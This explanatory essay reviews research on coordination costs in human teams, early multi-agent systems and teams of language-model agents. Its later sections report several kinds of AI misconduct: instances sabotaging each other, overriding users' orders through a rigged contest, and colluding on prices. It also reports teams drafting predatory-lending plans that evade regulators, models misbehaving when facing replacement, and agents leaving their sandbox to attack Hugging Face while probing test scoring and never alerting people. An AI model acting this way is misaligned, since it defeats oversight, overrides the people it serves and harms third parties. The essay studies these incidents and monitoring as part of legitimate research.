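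Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity, but adding two measures of collaboration raised this to almost half. Developers were less productive when more of their edits changed code that somebody else had written, which makes sense because they first have to understand it. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes earlier work by Scholtes's group that used such edits to estimate coordination costs and also linked rising costs to falling productivity.

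Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated Gote's analysis on ten projects, using four programs to extract the data. Larger teams had lower productivity per member with all four programs. The results for collaboration were much less stable, and the correlation between productivity and editing other people's code varied widely between programs. The evidence for the effect of team size is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation of it.

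Some of the drop may come from how Gote and colleagues defined a team rather than from coordination costs. They counted anyone who contributed code within a 42-week period as a member. Popular projects attract many people who fix one small thing and leave, which lowers the average even if they don't slow anyone else down. These studies also compare projects of different sizes, so they do not directly test Brooks's claim about adding people to a late project.

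Other research on team size, cited by Gut and Goldman, has mixed results. Lavazza and colleagues found no clear advantage or disadvantage of larger teams in most of the commercial projects they studied. Murić and colleagues studied open-source projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found that larger teams were more productive per person, although the effect weakened beyond ten people. Productivity was highest when a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally, much as in Brooks's surgical team.

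### A large team that beat independent workers

An experiment can separate the effect of team size from other differences between projects. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 Twitter messages about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. Members could chat and edit each other's reports, but nobody told them how to organize themselves. Their pay depended on their own working time and their team's performance.

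People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also shifted towards easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events and more time removing irrelevant messages, which took only a click. Many people in the larger teams complained that there were too many members to coordinate.

The larger teams nevertheless did better. Mao and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1, combining the share of its reports that were correct with the share of real events it included. They compared the teams' maps with the pooled reports of the same number of people working alone. Small teams generally did worse than the pooled reports, but teams of 16 or more did better, scoring 0.535 on average compared with 0.348.

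Independent workers did not have to talk to each other, but their results still had to fit together. Their pooled reports included more of the real events than the teams' maps did. But the number of wrong reports also rose as the group grew, so their overall score peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then fell. Team members could see each other's reports, correct them and avoid repeating them. Merging and checking the independent reports afterwards might have removed much of the teams' advantage, although that would also be a form of coordination.

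Only eight teams had 16 or more members, and none of the participants had much experience. On average, these teams scored about as well as a volunteer group that had mapped the same typhoon over 12 hours, but their maps were still far from accurate. The experiment shows that a large team can gain more from its extra members than it loses to coordination, but it doesn't show that such a team can be dependable.

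### Agents before language models

AI researchers were working on these problems by the late 1970s. They wanted to connect several computers, which often received data from sensors in different places, to solve problems that no single computer could solve alone.

One difficulty was deciding which computer should do what. A central controller could become a bottleneck, and it might lack information about which machines were free or had the right data. Reid Smith's contract net, published in 1980, let the machines negotiate instead. A machine with a task to assign announced the task and its requirements to the others. Suitable machines sent bids, and the first machine gave the task to the best bidder. The winner could divide the task again and announce the parts in the same way. Smith demonstrated the method on a sensing problem but did not measure how often it succeeded. It helped match work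 to machines, but a good match does not ensure that the finished pieces agree with one another.

In a 1981 paper, Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill proposed that machines handle inconsistency by exchanging tentative partial results and revising them as more evidence arrived. Designers usually tried to give each machine complete and correct data before it started work, which could require a great deal of communication. In some problems this was impossible, because no machine could finish its part without information about the others' progress. Under Lesser and Corkill's approach, if one machine located a vehicle in the north by sound and another observed it moving south, each report could help correct errors in the other. They explored the idea in several areas, including sensor interpretation and traffic light control. The approach depends on errors producing contradictions that the machines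 can detect, so a mistake consistent with all the evidence would go uncorrected.

Machines that shared results in this way could still waste effort by working on the same part of the problem or by producing results in an unhelpful order. Edmund Durfee and Lesser developed partial global planning to prevent this, and described it fully in 1991. Each machine made its own plan and sent a summary to others. When a machine detected that several plans served a larger goal, it combined them into a partial plan for the group, which it used to reorder its own work. The machines kept updating these plans, so they could start before they all agreed. Durfee and Lesser tested how this coordination affected the group's work in a simulation of machines tracking vehicles.

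The next system grew out of failures among simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises, which Tambe (1997) describes in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. Programmers had given the pilots a specific plan for each expected situation. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the group waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off a fight and flew home without telling the others. One pilot processed its orders faster than its teammates and left them behind at the base. Programmers could fix each failure by adding another special rule, but new failures kept appearing.

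Tambe replaced these special rules with a general model of teamwork called STEAM. Before starting a joint task, the agents ask each other to commit to it and wait for confirmation. After that, an agent that finds the goal complete, impossible or no longer relevant must make sure the others know before it abandons the task. The agents also track which roles the task requires. When the scout crashes, they can conclude that nobody is scouting and give the role to another agent, or return home if none can take it.

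Reporting everything would have overwhelmed the team, so STEAM weighs the value of each message against its cost. When a joint task ends, an agent tells its teammates if

τC > c,

where τ is the probability that they do not already know, C is the cost of leaving them uninformed, and c is the cost of the message. If a message costs 1 unit and ignorance would cost 50, the agent should send it unless it is at least 98% sure that the others know. In practice, Tambe used rough values such as "low" and "high," and people had to supply the costs.

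Tambe compared the STEAM team with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless one that rarely did. Four agents of each type attempted an attack mission under six sets of conditions. The STEAM and cautious teams completed it every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, at first because its members got stuck on the way and later because they left some teammates stranded. With more than six agents, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time.

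Teams of the same size therefore had very different coordination costs depending on their rules. Too little communication can look efficient until something unexpected happens. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it performed badly when the transport helicopters arrived late.

Tambe reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for the transport mission but only 110 for simulated football, partly because the players could not tell when a teammate had failed, for instance by misplacing a pass. A duty to report failures does not help if no agent notices them. The largest of these teams had 16 members, and human experts defined their missions and gave them criteria for success and failure. Language-model agents can take on much more varied work, but often without such clear criteria.

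### Which human costs disappear?

An organization of AI instances avoids some of the problems that Brooks had in mind. A developer can start another instance in seconds, without hiring anyone, and it already has the same general skills as the others. It does not get tired, but it is less certain whether it would slack off in a larger group, as people do.

A new AI instance still has to learn about the project. It can read its colleagues' notes without interrupting them, whereas a new programmer takes up their time with questions. But an instance that starts each session with an empty context needs this introduction every time, while a person needs it only once. If 80 instances each need 20,000 tokens of background per session, together they read 1.6 million tokens each time before starting work.

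Messages add to what the instances have to read. If each of 80 instances sends the others a 200-token update, the group has to read about 1.3 million tokens. A shared 2,000-token summary would reduce this to 160,000, but somebody has to write it and decide what to leave out.

Replacing people with AI instances does not remove the dependencies between tasks. If one part of a program needs the result of another, the instance writing the first part has to wait or guess. Faster instances shorten the wait, but adding more instances does not. Instances can also make conflicting decisions, because running the same model does not give them access to what the others have just decided.

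Out-of-date information may be the hardest coordination cost to remove. Suppose each instance changes some shared code once every ten hours on average, and each task takes one hour. The chance that another instance changes the shared code during a given task is about 10% with two instances and about 85% with twenty. Making all the instances ten times faster would not help, because the changes would also come ten times as often. Cutting each task to a tenth of its length would lower the risk with twenty instances to about 17%, but they would have to check the shared code ten times as often.

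## Coordination costs measured in teams of language-model agents

The effort a human team spends on coordination is hard to measure because the same people can't do a job for the first time twice, once alone and once together. Copies of a language model can, and researchers can count every token the copies use. Several groups have run such comparisons since late 2025.

### One agent or several on the same budget

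Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This Google and MIT group is not the one that measured how often models share wrong answers.) In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator divided the work among three agents and checked what they returned. In a decentralized team, three equal agents debated for three rounds. A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let the other agents talk to one another.

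The researchers tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and with eight of the models on two more sets. This made 260 combinations. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and each team had the same total budget as the single agent, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
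|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The largest relative gain over a single agent was 80.8%, from 35% to 63%. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, from 57% to 17%. Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). Across all teams and task sets, the average relative change was −0.3%.

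The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting was not easy to divide. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

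The independent teams never voted, so their poor results are not evidence against voting. Even the best teams failed more than a third of the financial tasks.

### Seventeen times as many errors?

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor for each kind of team. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized ones, with the single agent set at 1. The 17.2 can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as the single agent, which already failed about half its tasks.

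The paper defines amplification in two ways. At the level of whole tasks, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

(1 − P_team)/(1 − P_single),

where P is the success rate. The average success rates were 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents, which gives a factor of 1.18. Centralized teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, so their factor is about 1.01.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the second definition, which uses traces (the full records of what the agents wrote and did). The researchers used the tokens in these traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor of 17.2 therefore measures wasted effort more than wrong results.

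Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between teams to whether anyone checks the work. In an independent team, each agent's mistakes go straight into the combined output, whereas in a centralized team a coordinator can catch some of them first. Consistent with this, agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. But letting workers talk to each other, as hybrid teams do, raised the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, from 1.8% in centralized teams to 12.4%.

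### How much the formula can predict

To predict which arrangement suits a task, the researchers fitted a formula to all 260 results. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the numbers of agents and tools, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. On combinations held back from the fitting, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula with only ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little to the prediction.

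The formula was better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. But those cases came from the same six task sets. When the researchers tried three newer models on web research, the formula ranked the hybrid team first every time, but the hybrid was never the best. A fit like this can provide rough guidance for similar tasks and models, but it cannot forecast how an organization would do on a new kind of work.

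Kim and colleagues also derived a threshold from the formula. Once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks in a set, adding agents tends to reduce success. The threshold depends on how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate, and that relationship is no longer significant after they allow for similarities among results from the same task set (p = 0.105). They call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in the same test, but that shows only that tasks easier for one agent are generally easier for teams too.

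The threshold also gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the software and command-line tasks, although each had only 20 tasks. Office tasks were an exception, where decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

### What an equal budget leaves out

The gains in financial analysis are more convincing because the budgets were equal, so a team couldn't win merely by using more tokens. But the experiment doesn't show what a team would achieve with a larger budget, which most designs for reliable organizations need. MAKER, for example, collected at least three votes on every move.

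When a team shares a token budget meant for one agent, its members have few tokens to reason with on each turn. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. At 4,800 tokens per attempt, that is about 170 tokens per turn for a team and 670 for a single agent. The researchers' fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn.

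It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. The paper reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams. If both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often, the two figures should be almost the same. The equal budget may cover only the agents' reasoning, not the messages they send and read, in which case the teams had more tokens.

### Fourteen ways to fail

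Success rates don't show why a team failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their coauthors (2025) examined records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, which they developed from the records instead of starting with a fixed list. Their annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The researchers then used a language model to label more records.

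The 14 failure types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes each group's share from an early version of the catalogue, which covered more than 200 runs. Problems with the system's specification or design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 42% of failures. Misalignment between agents, such as restarting a conversation without reason or withholding information, made up 37%. Verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result, made up the remaining 21%. A later version covers 1,642 runs, with roughly similar proportions.

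Some of these failures aren't costs of teamwork, since a single agent can also repeat a step or forget what happened earlier. The first group is therefore weak evidence of whether one agent would have done better. The shares are proportions of the failures that occurred, so they don't measure how often a system fails.

The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several language models classified the same failed runs and sometimes disagreed about the cause. The types of failure also depend on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studied agents with private information, found that three of the types, including repeated steps and lost history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

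Two of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company by giving agents job titles such as manager and programmer. Cemri and Pan tried redesigning ChatDev, concluded that its failures needed more complex solutions, and conjectured that better models alone would not be enough. But both systems date from 2023, and later designs do better. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, MetaGPT completed 51% of the required functions in five web applications. A newer team design completed 84% but used four times as many tokens.

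### When nobody has all the data

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided a data set equally among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for an answer based on the whole set, so the agents had to communicate. The simplest of the 30 tasks, such as finding a maximum, needed only a short summary from each agent. Others, such as calculating running totals, needed exchanges between neighbors. The hardest, such as sorting a list, could require information from every agent. The researchers ran each task with three open models, six team sizes and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

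DeepSeek-V3.1 was the strongest of the three models. In its teams of two, 61% of agents submitted the right answer, compared with 18% in teams of 100. On the hardest tasks, no agent in a team of 50 or more got the answer right.

Larger teams also had more data to process, which made their tasks harder. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

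| Team size | Simplest tasks, one agent with all the data | Simplest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent with all the data | Hardest tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The single agent did better every time, but its success rate also fell sharply as the data grew. It could receive all the data at once, so the experiment never tested data too large for one context, which would make a team necessary.

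Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents exchanged information well but combined it badly. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When looking for a maximum, for instance, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which collected the results. But on the hardest tasks, having such a leader made the results worse, because that agent received more data than it could handle.

The researchers' breakdown of failures supports only part of their conclusion. In 37% of the runs they classified, agents submitted an answer too early, in one case after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents did not agree on an answer. In 29%, an agent had all the data but miscalculated, for example answering 619 instead of 620. Some runs had more than one problem. Only the miscalculations are clearly failures to combine information, since an agent that submits too early has not finished collecting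 it.

Premature answers should be fairly easy to prevent. A program could reject any answer submitted before every agent has reported, and Liu and colleagues recommend formal checkpoints of this kind. Their experiment required teams to invent their own procedures and did not include a planned hierarchy. The results are therefore a warning about leaving a hundred agents to organize themselves, at least with open models from 2025.

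### The price of an extra agent

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. To find out how token use grows with team size, Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including a shop and a library system. All the agents ran on Kimi K2.

As the teams grew, the average number of tokens per agent fell, reached its lowest point at about eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose. The total kept rising.

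Eight is therefore not the cheapest team size. An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of planning regardless of team size, each agent uses 10,000 for its own work, and communication takes 1,000 times the square of the number of agents, n. The average per agent is then

64,000/n + 10,000 + 1,000n.

The average number of tokens used per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 26,000. But the team uses 208,000 tokens in total, while a single agent would need only 75,000. The average falls at first because more agents share the planning, not because the project takes fewer tokens.

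Wu and colleagues note that their measure, tokens per agent, leaves out the quality of the result. Larger teams could be worth the extra tokens if they produced working applications more often. In a separate test on five applications, their team design completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. With so few applications, the difference in quality could easily be due to chance.

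Giving some roles to a cheaper model can reduce the cost. Cursor's cheapest SQLite run used an expensive planner and inexpensive workers. On web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than the reverse by 2 to 5 percentage points, with models from each of the three companies. Differences that small may be due to chance on 100 tasks, and a team made up entirely of the stronger model did better than either arrangement. Cursor's planners also had far more to decide than a coordinator of three web searchers.

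### Eighty agents and one game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a store of code. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and action that ran at an unplayable speed.

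The size of the group mattered more, at least for older models. An agent that changes the code submits a proposal, which takes effect only when someone merges it into the shared version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposals merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents submitted 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but most were still open at the end. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

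Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals but mostly kept to their own files. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to files that the agent had largely written itself. By this measure, the typical agent shared very little. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5, the newest, had agents that both shared much code and merged most of their proposals.

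Anthropic regards the separate files as a lack of collaboration, but they could also be good design. Simon would have approved of parts that rarely interact, and the study of 201 open-source projects found that developers were less productive when they edited other people's code. Keeping to separate files is a problem only if the parts don't fit together. This experiment doesn't show whether they did, because every group's game was poor, including Sonnet 5's. The share of merged proposals is also a weak measure of success, since agents can merge a change that makes the game worse.

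### Do better agents need teams less?

These results could mean that better models will make teams unnecessary. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, a July 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, expresses a similar view in its title. In Silo-Bench and Anthropic's hidden-profile test, a single agent with all the information beat the teams. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tran and Kiela in which single agents outperformed teams on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of tokens to think with.

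The other possibility is that better models will make teams workable. Sonnet 5 could share code without the conflicts that blocked older models. In the hidden-profile test, only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly. When Kim and colleagues tried newer models on web research, Gemini 3.0 Pro completed 36% of tasks alone and 50% in its best team, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% to 48%. Choosing the best of four teams after the fact exaggerates such gains, but luck probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's 14-point gain.

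The two readings are compatible, because a team can be useless for one task and valuable for a longer one. Suppose an agent working alone completes a task with probability s, and errors occur at a constant rate. A team's cross-checks remove three quarters of the errors that would ruin the task, but coordination problems spoil some attempts, and only a fraction c escapes them. The team then succeeds with probability

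c × s^(1/4).

The team does better than a single agent whenever s, the single agent's chance of success, is below c^(4/3), where c is the chance that coordination doesn't spoil the attempt. If coordination spoils one attempt in five, c is 0.8 and the threshold is 74%. On a task that one agent completes 90% of the time, the team would succeed 78% of the time. On a task six or seven times as long, the single agent's chance falls to 50% and the team's to 67%.

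If models improve, more of today's tasks will rise above the threshold, and teams will waste tokens on them. The longer tasks that people then attempt will still fall below it. If models also get better at coordinating, the threshold will rise. It would be 93% if coordination failures spoiled one attempt in 20 instead of one in five.

For reliability, c matters more than the threshold, because c caps the team's success rate however capable its members are. An organization that loses one project in five to coordination problems is at most 80% reliable, unless something detects and repairs those problems. Cursor's four successful SQLite runs suggest that good rules, helped by a compiler, can limit such losses. But four runs are too few to show that the losses are rare, since even if c were 0.8, all four runs would avoid them about 41% of the time.

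## Whether the organization pursues the goal it was given

An organization can coordinate well and make few mistakes but still fail the people who set it up by carrying out a task they did not want. Whether those people can rely on it is therefore a separate question from how well it pursues its actual goal.

Suppose an organization pursues the intended goal with probability g, and completes whatever it attempts with probability e. People get the result they wanted with probability g × e, and a completed project they did not want with probability (1 − g) × e. With g at 95%, raising e from 10% to 90% raises the chance of a wanted result from 9.5% to 85.5%, but also raises the chance of an unwanted one from 0.5% to 4.5%. Voting and testing mainly improve e. They do little to raise g if the voters share the wrong aim or the tests leave out what people care about.

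### The principal-agent problem

Economists call a version of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, here meaning anyone who acts for someone else, and the agent has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The agent may hide its actions, like an employee who slacks off when the manager is away, or hide information, like a seller who doesn't mention a used car's faults. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what the principal gets.

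*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner can see how much gold comes out but not how hard the miner works. Each find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the mine yields $1,000 on average. If the owner pays a $100 bonus for each large find, the miner works hard and the owner keeps an average of about $1,433.

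Rauba and his coauthors argue that a planner and its workers are in a similar position. Workers read material that never enters the planner's context, and their explanations may leave out the reasoning behind a decision. The researchers also argue that the planner's goals can conflict with the workers' goals, and they cite simulations in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

Copies of one model might seem to escape the problem because they have no private interests, such as a salary, career or family. If the planner and the worker are the same model with the same values, the worker should pursue the same goal as the planner, and the organization could save much of what firms spend on bonuses and supervision.

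But an instance's goal depends on its instructions and context as well as its model. Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The copies could talk to each other, yet they all started betraying at the same time, which lowered their total reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a similar problem in a game where players can contribute to a shared fund or live off other players' contributions. The language-model agents cooperated in roughly 40% to 60% of their early choices, and cooperated less over the course of ten rounds. Each player in these games had its own score, which was enough to create a private interest. An organization may also create private interests when it tells each instance to complete its own task.

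Copies that cooperate with each other can also work against the people who rely on them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's public prices to the penny when they had no channel at all. A company that had AI units bid against each other to keep costs down might therefore get very little competition.

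### Three copies with contradictory orders

Anthropic tested what happens when orders conflict by telling three instances of the same model to translate a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the instances knew about the others. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each model.

With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine, and disguised their own software as someone else's. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, repeatedly failed to consider what the other instances were trying to do, though an instance could have guessed that the others had orders much like its own.

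With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, meaning that all three instances agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one instance forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. In some Mythos 5 runs, though, an instance won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated.

Instances can also reach a truce without giving their users what they asked for. The program could end up in only one language, so the best response was probably to report the contradiction and wait. In many of the truces, the instances cleaned up their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest, without any user's agreement, to see which language made the program perform best. The losers then abandoned their users' orders. The instance assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked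 for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust.

These instances had no common superior, but in most organizations they would. Even so, a planner can issue contradictory orders by mistake, and separate planners can do so without knowing it, as when Cursor's planners had three packages built for the same purpose. If a long project produced 50 such conflicts and each independently had a 98% chance of ending in a truce, there would be only a 36% chance that all 50 did. The instances might also do lasting damage before they reached a truce.

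### When a team drops the ethical limits

An organization can also be misaligned even when all its members have the same goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks, in each of which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a proposal, for example to increase a bank's lending profits or to shrink a company's workforce. The researchers based each scenario on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the proposal. A language model then scored the proposal's usefulness with a rubric from consulting competitions, covering qualities such as innovation, practicality and savings.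 It scored ethics with a rubric based on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In this study, a "misaligned" proposal is one that departs from that document.

The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles and attracts as many views as possible. The researchers had made false articles more popular on average, and the ethics score depended on how many false articles the program recommended. The other task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business score depended on the average cost per patient, and the ethics score on the share of sepsis cases the program missed.

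With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three groups of tasks. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
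| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The difference could be large, as it was for the bank's request. In a shorter account with the same title, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and giving them loans that refinanced automatically. It also planned how to attract less attention from regulators.

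Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. They also had crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics, rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38, while the language model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The crowdworkers therefore also rated single agents as more ethical, though by a somewhat smaller margin.

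The effect depended heavily on the model. The ethics gaps between single agents and teams were similar for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low on ethics as teams did, so there was little gap. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse than its single agents on the business goal because they had trouble sending emails in the right format. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, single agents and teams both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained.

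The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies and groups of equals. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics had the largest influence on how ethically the consultancy acted, and the shape of the organization mattered much less.

Shen and colleagues read the records of the runs to find out why teams behaved differently. Dividing the work seemed to make agents overlook ethics. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected profits did not. A single agent always worked on the whole problem. The same difference appeared in the news programs. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

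Objections also failed to stop the work. Some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later messages. In one news run, a programmer asked a colleague to approve a plan that would maximize misinformation, and the colleague approved it even though its own program was more balanced.

How a team handles objections can greatly affect whether it carries out a harmful task. Suppose each agent independently has a 90% chance of refusing. One agent working alone would go ahead 10% of the time. A team of five that needed everyone's consent would almost never go ahead, but if any willing member could bypass the others, the team would go ahead 41% of the time. Such a team can be less ethical than its typical member. Copies would often agree about whether to refuse, so the real difference may be smaller.

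It is debatable whether the teams strayed from their goal. The clients asked for profit, and by that standard the single agents strayed further. But most clients would also expect a proposal to stay within the law, and an organization that does not do this is unreliable for them. A planner could copy such limits into every worker's task, as a mission order does. Adding reviewers may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review did not close the gap.

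The tasks were designed to make profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams would cause harm in ordinary work. Opus 4.5's better results suggest that training a model to behave well can also improve the behavior of its teams, but the news task shows that developers can't rely on this.

### An organization nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

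Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They still tried to pass, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scoring worked.

Nobody had told the agents to form an organization, but they quickly developed many features of one. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Agents appointed owners for shared resources, and some later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Agents could also veto a proposal or ask others to hold off, and the vetoes sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher to get access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

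Many agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest, and METR noticed no free-riding. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports part of the argument about copies, since these agents had much less trouble with selfishness than a human group might. But helping each other did not make them faithful to OpenAI. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing it. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

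According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, the training that makes instances good workers could also make it easy for another agent to recruit them for a different goal.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that a situation that leads one instance to misbehave may lead many others to do the same. Requiring two instances to approve a dangerous action would then add little protection. Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, preferably one from a different family.

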